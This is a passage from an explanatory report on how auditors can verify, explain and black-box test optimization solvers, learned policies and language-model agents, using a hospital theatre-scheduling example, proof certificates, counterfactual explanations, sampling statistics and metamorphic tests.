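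The largest DRAT-style proofs come from mathematics and indicate how much processor time and storage this kind of checking can require. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports on a proof about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that can be the side lengths of a right-angled triangle). Solving the problem took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof to a detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The detailed version filled 389 terabytes. *A SAT Solver and Computer Algebra Attack on the Minimum Kochen-Specker Problem* (2023) reports about 40 terabytes of proofs for one size of a problem from quantum theory.

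*Happy Ending* (2024) avoided the storage problem by passing the proof to a verified checker while the solver was still writing it. This suits a researcher better than an auditor who arrives six months later, because the auditor must either trust the record that the check succeeded or run everything again. A checker can also query the solver instead of reading the whole proof. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a prototype that checked most test cases about 1,000 times faster than a basic proof checker, but the proving side had to do so much more work that total computation increased.

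### VeriPB, for yes-or-no decisions with numbers

Many scheduling decisions are yes or no, such as whether a given patient goes into a given block. In a pseudo-Boolean problem every variable is 1 or 0, and the rules and objective are weighted sums. VeriPB is a proof format and checker for these problems. *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues, 2022) describes its basic steps, which are adding rules, multiplying them, and dividing them and rounding up. For example, dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 3 by 2 gives x + y ≥ 1.5, and rounding up gives x + y ≥ 2, so both decisions must be yes.

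VeriPB can also certify shortcuts that discard feasible plans. Suppose a hospital has two identical theatres. Swapping their lists gives an equally good plan, so a solver can save time by requiring theatre 1 to have at least as many operations as theatre 2. It could instead safely require theatre 1 to have no more hours of work than theatre 2. But using both rules together could rule out the best plan. If that plan puts three long operations in one theatre and two short ones in the other, it breaks one rule as it stands and the other when the lists are swapped. Bogaerts and colleagues warn that even experienced modellers get such combinations wrong. A VeriPB proof has to show how to turn any discarded plan into another that is at least as good, here by swapping the lists.

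This makes it possible to certify some of the presolving that VIPR cannot. *Certifying MIP-Based Presolve Reductions for 0–1 Integer Linear Programs* (Hoen, Oertel and colleagues, 2024) does so for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. A model that also chooses start times to the minute would have to be reformulated before the method applied. Proofs of symmetry used to require enormous numbers, which made large cases impractical, but Anders and colleagues found an encoding that sped up checking by orders of magnitude. They also pair VeriPB with a formally verified checker called CakePB.

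### How much proofs cost

Writing a proof usually adds a manageable amount of time to solving. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) covers a solver that tries to satisfy as many weighted conditions as it can. Proof writing added 19% to the median solving time, but for a tenth of the problems the solver took more than 4.6 times as long. Checking took a median of about 43 times as long as solving, which the paper considers too slow for practical use. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025), on problems with several objectives at once, also reports that writing proofs adds little time but checking them is slow.

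*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports the opposite experience with VIPR. It divides a mathematical problem into 38 parts, which took more than 11 hours to solve and produced 14 GB of certificates that were checked in 1,970 seconds. Earlier researchers had estimated that a certificate for a single undivided run would exceed a terabyte. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) falls in between. Its solver alternates between finding conflicts among the rules and finding the optimal way to resolve them.

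| Work | Format | Extra solving time to write the proof | Checking time ÷ solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* | VIPR | About 100% | 0.05 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 39 easier problems | VIPR | About 100% | 0.24 |
| Ihalainen and colleagues | VeriPB | 11% (median) | 5.9 (median) |
| *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* | VeriPB | 14–29% (mean) | 10–30 (mean) |
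| *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* | VeriPB | 19% (median) | 43 (median) |

The table somewhat overstates VIPR's advantage. Its ratios are small partly because exact solvers are slow, and the problems differ from row to row. But the designs also differ, since a VIPR file gives the weights for every sum, while VeriPB lets the solver skip details that the checker must then work out.

A better model of the problem can reduce the work of checking more than a better checker can. *LeanCSP* (2026) describes a method for certifying both changes to a model and the resulting answer. In one test, a proven symmetry rule cut the proof from 391 MB to 10 kB and the checking time from 183 seconds to 5 milliseconds. The gain depends on how much symmetry the problem has, so a hospital whose surgeons and theatres all differ would probably benefit less.

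### Do solvers actually get it wrong?

Solvers do sometimes give wrong answers, though apparently not often. Ihalainen and colleagues used a fast solver for most of the solving and a slower, proof-writing solver to confirm the final claim. This exposed nine false claims of optimality by Gurobi, a commercial solver, on four problems, and four wrong results from the exact version of SCIP. The SCIP errors were presumably programming mistakes, since exact arithmetic rules out rounding errors. The benchmark had 1,786 problems, but the method calls a solver repeatedly on each one, so these counts don't give an error rate applicable to hospital schedules.

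Programming mistakes are hardly surprising in software as large as the solver SCIP, which grew from about 704,000 lines of code to more than a million in ten years, according to Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner. They built a tool that shrinks a problem on which a solver fails until the cause is easy to see. It helped with 24 of the 51 documented fixes to SCIP's mixed-integer code over several releases. One wrong answer that a user had reported stayed unexplained for more than three years. The tool traced it to presolving, a stage that a VIPR certificate would not have covered, where a routine had calculated the largest possible value of a sum as 153,600 instead of 313,600.

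Without certificates, people can run several solvers on the same problem and compare the results, which Cheung and colleagues describe as the best that many users could do. Disagreement reveals an error, but solvers can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a mistake or accept the same small violation of a rule.

### When the solver stops early

Large problems often run out of time. The solver then reports the best plan it has found and an optimality gap, the difference between that plan's score and a proven ceiling on every plan. As a percentage:

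gap = (ceiling − score of best plan found) ÷ ceiling

Suppose the theatre solver had stopped with three A and one B, for 19 points, before it tried four A. The ceiling on the remaining plans was 20.67, which rounds down to 20 because scores are whole numbers. The gap between the score and the ceiling is (20 − 19) ÷ 20 = 5%. Some solvers divide by the score instead, so an auditor should ask which formula the solver used.

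A gap is the most by which a plan could fall short of the best one. If the solver had found four A straight away and stopped with a ceiling of 21, it would have reported a gap of nearly 5% even though the plan was the best. An auditor can check a gap in the same way as a claim of optimality, by confirming that the plan is feasible and the ceiling is valid. Cheung and colleagues used unfinished certificates to do this for runs that hit their limits on time or file size.

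"Optimal" in a solver's log may also mean "within a permitted gap". In their tests on nonlinear problems, Hojny and colleagues count a problem as solved once the gap is 0.01%. On a €10 million delivery plan, that is about €1,000, which few firms would mind. But a small gap in points can make a large difference to particular people. If the hospital accepts any plan within 5%, a plan with four A patients and a plan with three A patients and one B patient both qualify, so whether the B patient has an operation depends on which plan the solver finds first. The hospital may want a separate rule for choosing among nearly equal plans.

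### Heuristics and learned policies

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for building a plan quickly. One such rule fills the theatre with whichever operation earns the most points per hour. It would start with B, which earns 1 point an hour against about 0.83 for A. After three B operations the beds would run out, leaving the score at 12 points. The plan is feasible, but nothing in the output shows that another plan scores 20. Local search, which improves a plan by small changes, has the same weakness. Ihalainen and colleagues note that it cannot by itself establish a bound on the best score.

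Learned policies usually don't produce a proof that their plans are the best available, because training doesn't require them to rule out the alternatives. A policy could choose the best plan every time without producing any evidence that it had.

An auditor who has a written model can supply the missing ceiling. The weights of 0.75 and 0.5 apply to any theatre plan, however it was made, so the auditor could use them to show that the 12-point plan could be up to 9 points short of the best possible score. With the full certificate, the auditor could show that the shortfall is exactly 8 points. On larger problems, the ceiling may be well above what any plan can achieve, so a wide gap is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that the plan is bad.

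The comparison is harder for a policy that rearranges the day's schedule as emergencies arrive. Afterwards, an auditor can calculate the best possible schedule for that day, but only by using information that was not available at eight in the morning. That schedule is a valid upper bound on performance, but it would be unfair to count the whole gap between it and the policy's result as error.

### The model may still be wrong

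A certificate proves a claim about the formula or model that the solver received. Someone has to translate the real problem into that form and can make mistakes in doing so. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), on finding the smallest possible program for a task, reports this limit in its own proof. Its formula leaves out some candidates on the basis of a symmetry argument, which the DRAT proof does not check.

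A checker can also test the translation when the original problem is in a formal language. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) does this for the problem of finding the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its checker first confirms that the constraints match the original problem, then checks the proof that no lower-cost plan exists.

A hospital's request to a language-model agent is in ordinary English, so this solution isn't available. *RPX* (2026) certifies the changes that agents make to mixed-integer models by checking how the new model relates to the old one, but someone must validate the translation from English separately. An agent that omitted the bed limit could therefore produce a model, a plan and a valid certificate, and the hospital might not discover the omission until it ran out of beds.

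A certificate also cannot show that the data or the objective are right. All eight lines of the theatre proof would remain valid for a model in which operation A takes 6 hours, even if it really took 7. If the hospital raised the points for B enough, an equally short certificate could prove that a different plan was best. Both proofs would be correct, and choosing between the plans means deciding what a B operation is worth. A VIPR file does give the auditor the exact problem that the solver worked on, so she can compare the 6 hours with theatre records and ask who chose the points.

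## Can a schedule or route be explained to the people it affects?

A certificate can prove that four A and no B is the best theatre plan, but a B patient who asks why she has no operation probably wants to know why the hospital chose this plan over one that included her. An answer to that kind of question is called a contrastive explanation. A hospital with a conventional solver can produce one without following the solver's search. An analyst adds the rule b ≥ 1, meaning at least one B, and solves the problem again. The best score falls from 20 to 19, so the answer is that including a B patient would have lowered the score by one point.

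This lets the patient argue that one point in 20 is a small loss, or that the hospital scored B too low. Other methods can show, for example, what would have to change for her to get an operation. All of these methods can give answers that are true but misleading.

### Solving again with an extra rule

Gurobi's *Defending Your Model*, a guide from the company that sells the Gurobi solver, recommends answering questions about a plan by adding a rule and solving again. The new rule may leave no feasible plan, make the best plan worse, or make no difference to the score. In one of the guide's examples, an employee called Amy asks why she has to work five days in a row. Limiting her to four consecutive shifts raises the cost of the best schedule from 480 to 487, or about 1.5%, which is why she works the fifth day.

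The comparison is reliable only if the solver finishes both runs. If it stops each time within 2% of the best possible cost, a 1.5% difference may come entirely from where the two runs stopped rather than from Amy's shifts. The run with the extra rule might even produce the cheaper schedule.

The method also needs a written model. A learned policy has no list of rules to add to, so an auditor can only change its inputs and see what it does. If a language-model agent wrote a model and ran a solver, the auditor can add the rule to that model. If the agent wrote the schedule directly, asking it again for "at least one B" may change other parts of the schedule that the rule doesn't affect, and the auditor must separately check any reasons the agent gives.

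### When plans tie

Suppose the hospital had given B 5 points instead of 4. Three plans would then be equally good:

| Plan | Points | Theatre hours used (of 24) | Bed-days used (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Three A, one B | 20 | 22 | 5 |
| Two A, two B | 20 | 20 | 6 |

Requiring at least one B now doesn't worsen the best achievable score, and all three score equally on the objective. Which one the solver returns can depend on its settings or on the order of the input data.

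Making full use of the theatre or the beds played no part in the solver's choice between the two plans. The hospital could still give either as a reason afterwards, citing the theatre if the solver returned four A or the beds if it returned two of each.

For such cases, *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) recommends adding an explanation based on secondary criteria from outside the model. That explanation is honest only if those criteria actually decided the choice, so the hospital should write them down in advance. For example, if the hospital prefers to keep theatre time free for emergencies, it would choose two of each. It could also draw lots. If it does neither, a solver with fixed settings may break the same tie against the B patients every week.

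### When no plan meets the request

Suppose a patients' group asks for at least three A and at least three B operations, and wants to know why no feasible plan exists. Many solvers can search for a minimal conflict, a set of rules that no plan can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them would let some plan satisfy the rest. A simple way to find one is to remove the rules one at a time, putting a rule back only if the remaining rules no longer conflict.

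Here the search might return the group's two requests and the bed limit, because three A and three B need 9 bed-days and the hospital has only 6. In a similar distribution example from Gurobi, a planner asks why Denver doesn't supply New York. If it did, Detroit would have to send all 50 of its units to Seattle, which needs only 10.

A minimal conflict explains why a request fails, but resolving it may not make the request possible. Three A and three B also need 30 theatre hours, and the hospital has 24, which is a separate conflict. A search that stops at one conflict will report either the beds or the theatre, depending on the order in which it removes the rules. If it reported the beds and the hospital paid for three more bed-days, the request would still be impossible. Before paying, the hospital should make that change in the model and search again.

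### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher salary and more money in her account. Kurtz and colleagues developed a version for linear optimization. The person asking for an explanation states which plans she would favour and which quantities may change, and the method looks for the smallest change that makes a favoured plan optimal.

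The B patient favours any plan with at least one B. If only one quantity in the theatre model may change, these are the answers:

| Quantity that may change | Present value | Value needed | Best plan then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each B | 4 | 5 | Three plans tie |
| Theatre hours (increases only) | 24 | 28 | Four A, one B |
| Bed-days (increases only) | 6 | 8 | Two A, three B |
| Theatre hours for each B (decreases only) | 4 | No positive value works | Four A, no B |

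With two more bed-days, the best plan would include three B operations, even though the present plan leaves two bed-days empty. Operation B earns more points per theatre hour than A, but the hospital can't take advantage of this because each B patient needs a bed for two days. A manager who sees the empty bed-days might reasonably, but mistakenly, tell the patient that beds are not the problem.

The B patient gains a place if theatre hours rise to 28 but loses it at 30, when a fifth A operation fits instead. A small cut would also help her, because four A operations would no longer fit and the best plan would become three A and one B. The smallest change in theatre hours that gets her an operation is therefore to close the theatre a minute early. That answer is correct but of no use to her, so it matters that the person asking can restrict which changes are considered. Kurtz and colleagues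 show that the changes that work can fall into separate regions even when a plan may contain fractions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the method to whole-number problems, allowing changes in both the objective and the constraints.

Ties matter here too. Kurtz and colleagues call a counterfactual weak if at least one of the best plans is a favoured one, and strong if all of them are. Raising B to 5 points gives only a weak counterfactual, since the solver could still return four A. Any value above 5 gives a strong one. Two of each is then the only best plan until B reaches 10 points, when it ties with three B and no A, which also gives her a B operation. But there is no smallest number above 5, so there is no exact minimum value that would guarantee her a B operation.

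A relative counterfactual requires only that the favoured plan score close enough to the present one, not that it be the best. If the hospital accepts 95% of the best score, the plan with three A operations and one B qualifies without any change to the numbers. Relative counterfactuals are also much easier to compute than weak ones, which require finding new numbers and a plan that is optimal under them at the same time. That means multiplying one unknown by another, such as the points for B by the number of B operations. Kurtz and colleagues found that computing relative counterfactuals takes about as long as solving the original linear problem. However, relative counterfactuals show only that an acceptable plan exists, and the hospital still has to agree to use it.

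Counterfactuals are most useful to people who can act on them. Kurtz and colleagues' main example is a supplier to the United Nations' World Food Programme, which uses a model to choose the cheapest basket of food that meets nutritional needs. A supplier who learns what price would put her product in the basket can decide whether to offer it at that price. The B patient cannot change the points, the hours or the beds, so she can at most use a counterfactual to complain to someone who can change them.

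### Working backwards from a plan

Inverse optimization starts with a plan and finds objectives that would make it the best one. An auditor might use it when a hospital cannot state its priorities clearly. If staff keep choosing two A operations and two B operations, and an A operation is worth 5 points, then a B operation must be worth between 5 and 10 points to them.

An auditor using this method can mistake a rule for a preference. Suppose staff keep choosing three A operations and one B. However many points each operation is worth, this plan scores exactly halfway between four A and two of each, so it can be a best plan only if all three tie. The auditor would conclude that the hospital values A and B equally. But the hospital may in fact score B at 4 and have an unwritten rule that at least one B patient must have an operation.

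Every inverse problem also has a trivial answer in which every operation is worth zero points, so every feasible plan ties for best. The auditor therefore has to say beforehand which scores are plausible, and should check whether the inferred priorities predict plans she did not use to infer them.

### Simpler stand-ins

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a straight line or a small decision tree, that approximates a complicated system. To explain one decision, an analyst varies its inputs slightly, records what the system does and fits the surrogate to the results. The method works for solvers, heuristics and learned policies because it needs only inputs and outputs.

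The theatre example shows how a surrogate can mislead. As the theatre's opening time rises from 22 to 30 hours, one hour at a time, the number of B operations in the best plan is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The best-fitting straight line through these results is almost flat, falling by one thirtieth of an operation per hour. Someone who saw only the line would conclude that theatre hours hardly matter to B patients, although the number of B operations changes three times over this range.

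Surrogates can also contradict each other. If one predicts the plan and another the score, the predicted plan may not have the predicted score, or may break a rule. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) argues that explanations are unreliable when they ignore the structure of the problem. Its method, CLEMO, explains the score and the decisions consistently with that structure, and the paper illustrates it on shortest paths, packing and vehicle routing. A coherent surrogate can still fit badly, so an auditor should check how often it reproduces the system's actual plans. The same caution applies to *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026), which uses surrogates for the hard computation described above.

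### Plans that people can read in advance

All these methods explain a plan after the solver has made it. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) proposes a method meant to let workers predict the plan, for example when they will have to work overtime. The method is for problems that recur with different costs or travel times, such as finding a route through changing traffic. It selects a few plans, usually two or four, and a short series of yes-or-no questions that determines which plan to use in each situation. A driver might learn to take route 2 whenever traffic on a certain road is slow.

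Goerigk and Hartisch measured how much performance is lost when a rule chooses the route, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than one fixed route and 100% means taking the best route every time. On artificial road grids, with enough training data, a rule choosing among four routes scored within about three percentage points of a method that could freely pick the best of its own four routes each time. But they had built five types of traffic into each grid, which suits a method that sorts situations into types.

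The results were much weaker on real data from Chicago, which covered 4,363 traffic snapshots taken over 46 days. With four routes, a rule that could use the speed on any road scored 17.6% on new data, while one that could use only the day and time scored 2.7%. The Chicago test did not compare these rules with a free choice among four routes, so it does not show how much of the loss came from requiring a readable rule and how much from allowing only four routes.

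The better rule also explains less than it appears to, because a driver could apply it correctly every morning without knowing why it works. Many of the rules referred to roads along the shore of Lake Michigan, possibly because heavy traffic there is a good guide to the state of the whole network. Those roads may not be on the driver's route.

Another approach is to prefer familiar plans. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (Aigner et al., 2024) favours solutions that resemble those used in similar situations in the past, and finds that they can be only very slightly worse on the original objective. But past plans may have been unfair. If a hospital had always left out B patients, a plan that left them out again would count as easy to explain.

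### A readable rule in Google's data centres

The best-known readable rule in daily use comes from a language-model agent. In AlphaEvolve, as described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the system builds on the most promising ones. One of its products helps Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The difficulty is that a machine can run out of memory while its processors stand idle, or the reverse. The rule gives each machine a priority:

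priority = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each, the priority is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine where it would take a quarter of the processor capacity and three quarters of the memory, the priority is about −4.33. The first machine gets the job, and an engineer can explain that the second would have been left with plenty of processor capacity but little memory to use with it. Borg has already excluded machines that cannot run the job, so a poor priority can waste capacity but cannot send the job to one of them.

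By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, and Google DeepMind says it recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The company lists interpretability, predictability, and ease of debugging and deployment as advantages of readable code. The code also outperformed a learned policy, so readability did not reduce performance here. The 0.7% is the developer's own figure, and it measures the rule's gain over its predecessor, not the benefit of readability.

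Reading the formula does not explain why it beats other formulas. Engineers know that it does because they tested it in simulation and then in use. An earlier system, FunSearch, also used a language model to write programs, and its developers said that these programs tend to be interpretable. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines this claim for FunSearch's rules that assign items to bins as they arrive, and cites evidence that the rules fail to generalize to other versions of the problem. A person can therefore read every line of a rule without seeing where it will stop working.

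Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that FM Logistic used the AlphaEvolve system to improve routing efficiency by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year, but does not discuss whether planners or drivers can follow the result.

### Who is asking?

Google's engineers are responsible for the code they read, whereas a patient or a driver has a different relationship to the system. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, distinguish four roles. In the theatre example, they might ask the following questions:

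| Role | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner, such as the planning department | Does the model describe our theatre correctly? | The limits that bind, and the effect of changing them |
| Operator, such as the theatre manager | Will the list still work if an operation overruns? | New solutions with longer operation times |
| Affected person, such as the B patient | Why was I left out, and what would change that? | A contrastive explanation and the reason for the priorities |
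| Oversight body, such as a regulator | Did the hospital apply its rules, and do they disadvantage anyone? | Records and outcomes for many lists |

Aydın and colleagues argue that the field has mostly served the model owner. Their example is the shadow price, the weight given to each theatre hour or bed-day in the optimality proof. Shadow prices mean little to a patient and can mislead a manager. In their example, a manager might expect each extra theatre hour to add 0.75 points, but three extra hours add nothing because the hospital cannot perform a fraction of an operation.

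People affected by a decision often need less detail and more context. For a driver who expected route A and was given route B, it may be enough to know that route A has roadworks today. Aydın and colleagues describe research by Schild and others that automates such explanations by finding a small set of traffic conditions sufficient to explain why a route differs from the one a driver would take on empty roads. A patient whose operation was delayed because a trauma case took the only anaesthetist needs to know that trauma cases have priority, as well as that the anaesthetist was unavailable, or she may blame the delay on neglect.

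Explanations can also make things worse. Aydın and colleagues warn that working through one "what if" after another can further frustrate someone who is already upset. They also see little use in telling a job applicant that she would have succeeded if she were younger.

People sometimes understand a plan and still object to it. Kurtz and colleagues describe a proposal for Boston's public schools that would have saved $12 million a year and cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%. It would also have changed the start times of 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. Some of the communities that stood to lose protested strongly, and the district dropped the plan. A clearer explanation could hardly have removed their objection. At Netherlands Railways, staff found the work schedules for a new timetable boring. They eventually accepted them, but only after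 planners changed the schedules and explained them better, so it is hard to tell how much the explanation helped.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The University of Surrey's press release *We trust AI with life and death decisions* appears from its headline to address this question, since it goes on to say that people still don't challenge the AI's choices. The study behind it, by Wolfgang Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi in *Annals of Operations Research*, is about methods of explanation. It uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The theatre problem is similar but has two limits.

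Garn and Amirghasemi used interpretable machine-learning models to solve knapsack problems and applied explanation techniques to the solutions. They used the SAGE framework, which also appears in the earlier *Real-World Efficacy of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using the SAGE Framework* (Mill, Garn and Turner, 2024), to fit the explanations to their audience. One explanation might be that a plan contained too many heavy items. Garn and Amirghasemi conclude that such models can solve these problems effectively and make the solutions easier to understand, and they offer practical guidelines. Their results do not establish that people who receive the explanations make better decisions. The explanations also describe learned models, so a hospital that used a conventional solver would receive an explanation of a substitute model rather than of the solver itself.

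Aydın and colleagues, who strongly favour explanation, concede that researchers have not sufficiently validated its practical usefulness. They criticise studies that rely on hypothetical scenarios or on asking users how they feel. They cite evidence from trucking that the transparency of algorithmic systems is associated with drivers' sense of fairness, which is in turn associated with whether drivers intend to quit. This evidence concerns attitudes rather than the quality of decisions. Green noted in a review of oversight policies that explanations can also increase trust in wrong recommendations.

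Aydın and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how often people notice a flawed recommendation. A hospital could test this by giving managers a set of theatre lists, some with a planted error such as 6 hours for an operation that takes 7. Half the managers would see only the plan, and half would also see a contrastive explanation. The analyst would have calculated the explanation from the same wrong duration, so it would show that including a B patient lowers the score by a point. With the correct duration, the best plan includes two B patients. The managers who saw the explanation might well feel more confident and catch fewer errors.

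## What can an auditor learn by testing from outside?

A convincing explanation can rest on wrong data, so an auditor also needs evidence that does not depend on explanations. Black-box tests can provide this evidence because they use only a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor can often run the same test on a solver, a learned policy and a language-model agent. The main black-box methods differ in the kinds of access they require and the faults they miss.

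| Method | What the auditor does | Access needed | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Reviews decisions chosen by chance | A complete list of decisions and the facts behind each one | Rare faults, and harm to people who never reached the list |
| Paired test | Submits two cases that differ in one respect | Permission to submit invented cases | Faults that affect both cases equally |
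| Metamorphic test | Changes an input in a way that should have a known effect | The same, plus enough knowledge of the problem to predict the effect | Wrong data and wrong objectives |
| Simulation | Runs the system on artificial days | A working copy and a model of its surroundings | Anything that the model of the surroundings leaves out |
| Replay | Runs a recorded case again | A full audit trail and the original software version | Anything that nobody recorded |

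### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 300 decisions at random from a million and finds no fault. If a fraction q of all the decisions are faulty, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − q)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A fault rate above about 1% would therefore have produced a sample with no faults less than 5% of the time. The true rate could still be just below 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 faults among the million decisions. The upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean reviews, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many reviews.

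| Fault rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 |

The reviews in the last row would take one person about 14 years. The auditor needs somewhat fewer reviews if those reviews cover a large share of all decisions. Small samples often miss moderately rare faults too. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, a 2026 paper on auditing AI research agents, calculates that 96 independent trials have a 38% chance of missing an event that occurs in 1% of trials.

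*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the exact figure of 2,995 for a rate below 1 in 1,000 and notes that the formula requires independent cases and a sample size fixed in advance. Scheduled cases often aren't independent. Suppose the 300 decisions are all the operations from ten randomly chosen days, and the fault is an incorrect staffing file that affects every decision on the day it is used. The auditor has in effect checked ten days, and the upper limit on the share of affected days is 26%.

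The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they notice only half, 300 clean reviews support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. They may notice even fewer faults in schedules, since one patient's file doesn't show whether leaving her out was right.

An auditor who wants to stop as soon as the results look good enough needs a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers one for a related question, the chance that the next case will reveal a failure nobody has seen yet. The method updates an upper limit on that chance as results come in and lets testing stop once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. It controls the risk of stopping too early if the test cases are independent draws from the same source. It doesn't limit how often known failures will recur.

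### Looking where faults are likely

Suppose 100 of the million decisions are faulty, and 90 of them fall among the 10,000 decisions from days when an emergency disrupted the schedule. A random sample of 300 from the full million has about a 3% chance of including at least one faulty decision. If the auditor draws all 300 at random from the disrupted days, that chance rises to about 93%. This is a strong reason to target the sample when a single fault could kill someone.

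But testing only disrupted days tells her little about ordinary ones. The fault rate on disrupted days is 0.9%, against 0.01% overall, so reporting it as the hospital's general rate would overstate the problem by a factor of 90. She would also miss the ten faults on ordinary days, which might include the worst. She could instead draw a random sample from each group of days and weight the results by the size of the group. This gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, although the sample from ordinary days would have to be very large to reveal much about such a rare fault.

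### Changing one detail

Paired tests come from research on discrimination. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, describe a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names. An auditor can run the same kind of test on software much faster, but should use a test copy, because an invented patient in the live system could take a real patient's place.

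Cen and Alur treat an audit of this kind as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with something like a legal presumption that the system complies, and needs strong enough evidence to overturn it. Suppose she submits 1,000 pairs of patients who differ only in their home district, and in 970 pairs both patients get the same answer. In 22 of the other 30, the patient from the north does better. If neither district had an advantage, a split at least that favourable to the north would occur about 0.8% of the time.

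This reasoning works best when the system decides each case separately. A scheduling system decides cases together, so changing one patient's record can change what happens to the others. Suppose eight patients are waiting for operation A, the theatre has time for four, and the system prefers patients who can come in at short notice. The auditor marks four of the eight as available at short notice. All four get operations and the other four don't, so the mark seems to raise a patient's chance from 0% to 100%. But if she marked all eight, only four would get operations, the same as if she had marked nobody.

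The test proves that the mark affects who gets a place. But it greatly exaggerates what would happen if every patient became available at short notice, because the marked patients gained their places at the expense of the others. Statisticians call this interference. To measure the effect of a general change, the auditor has to compare a list with everyone marked to the same list with nobody marked. In a live hospital, she might randomly assign the two policies to different days, but this gives her much less evidence, since 300 patients treated over 20 days provide at most 20 daily results. If postponed patients return to the next day's list, the days affect each other too, and she may have to compare whole hospitals, which leaves even fewer results.

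A change that should make no difference can still alter a delivery plan. In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) added a copy of one customer, but with no order, to delivery problems with 100 customers. A learned policy called POMO then produced routes with a different total length in 82.8% of the valid tests, even after the researchers removed the extra stop. The median change was only 0.16% of the length of a good solution. A simple rule that always visits the nearest customer the van can serve failed the same test 52.7% of the time, so the problem is not limited to learned systems. An auditor who changes one parcel and follows only that parcel would miss the effects on other deliveries.

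### Predicting the effect of a change

The empty order is a metamorphic test, in which the tester changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. Such tests are useful when nobody knows the right answer. For example, *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) tests programs that decide whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. It rewrites each problem in an equivalent but simpler form, for which the program should give the same answer in about the same time or less. *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020) describes a test of software that schedules oil pipelines. If the testers raise the afternoon price of electricity, the software should schedule less pipeline operation at that time.

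These predictions can be plausible but wrong. In the pipeline test, an unchanged schedule could be correct if there were no other time to move the oil. In the theatre example, more hours can never lower the best score, but going from 28 hours to 30 removes the only B operation. An auditor who expected extra hours to help B patients would wrongly report a fault in the solver.

Nair and colleagues guard against this by also solving the original and altered problems with conventional solvers and discarding any pair that fails their checks. In one test, they added a stop halfway along one leg of the shortest tour of 100 cities. They discarded 422 of 1,000 such pairs because rounding the distances could break the expected link between the two problems, even though the solver had proved its answer optimal every time.

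They also rotated and reflected maps, which should leave the length of the best tour unchanged. The length of POMO's tour changed in 12.7% of tests with 20 cities and 89.5% of tests with 100. But its tours on the 100-city maps were on average about 0.35% longer than the shortest possible. A system can therefore fail a test often while its answers stay close to the best, so an auditor should report both how often it fails and how far its answers fall short.

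If two tours of the same map differ in length, the longer one exceeds the shortest possible tour by at least that difference. If they have the same length but visit the cities in a different order, both may be optimal. Passing a test that compares two versions of a problem proves less than failing it, because the system can make the same mistake on both. An operating-theatre scheduler that allowed 6 hours for a 7-hour operation could still pass a test that only renumbered the patients.

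Metamorphic tests can also help locate a fault. Nair and colleagues found that untrained copies of their power-grid models failed nearly the same tests as the trained ones, so training was not necessary for the failures. They have not compared the method's cost or effectiveness with that of ordinary accuracy checks, so it is unclear how much of an audit's budget to spend on it.

### Simulation and replay

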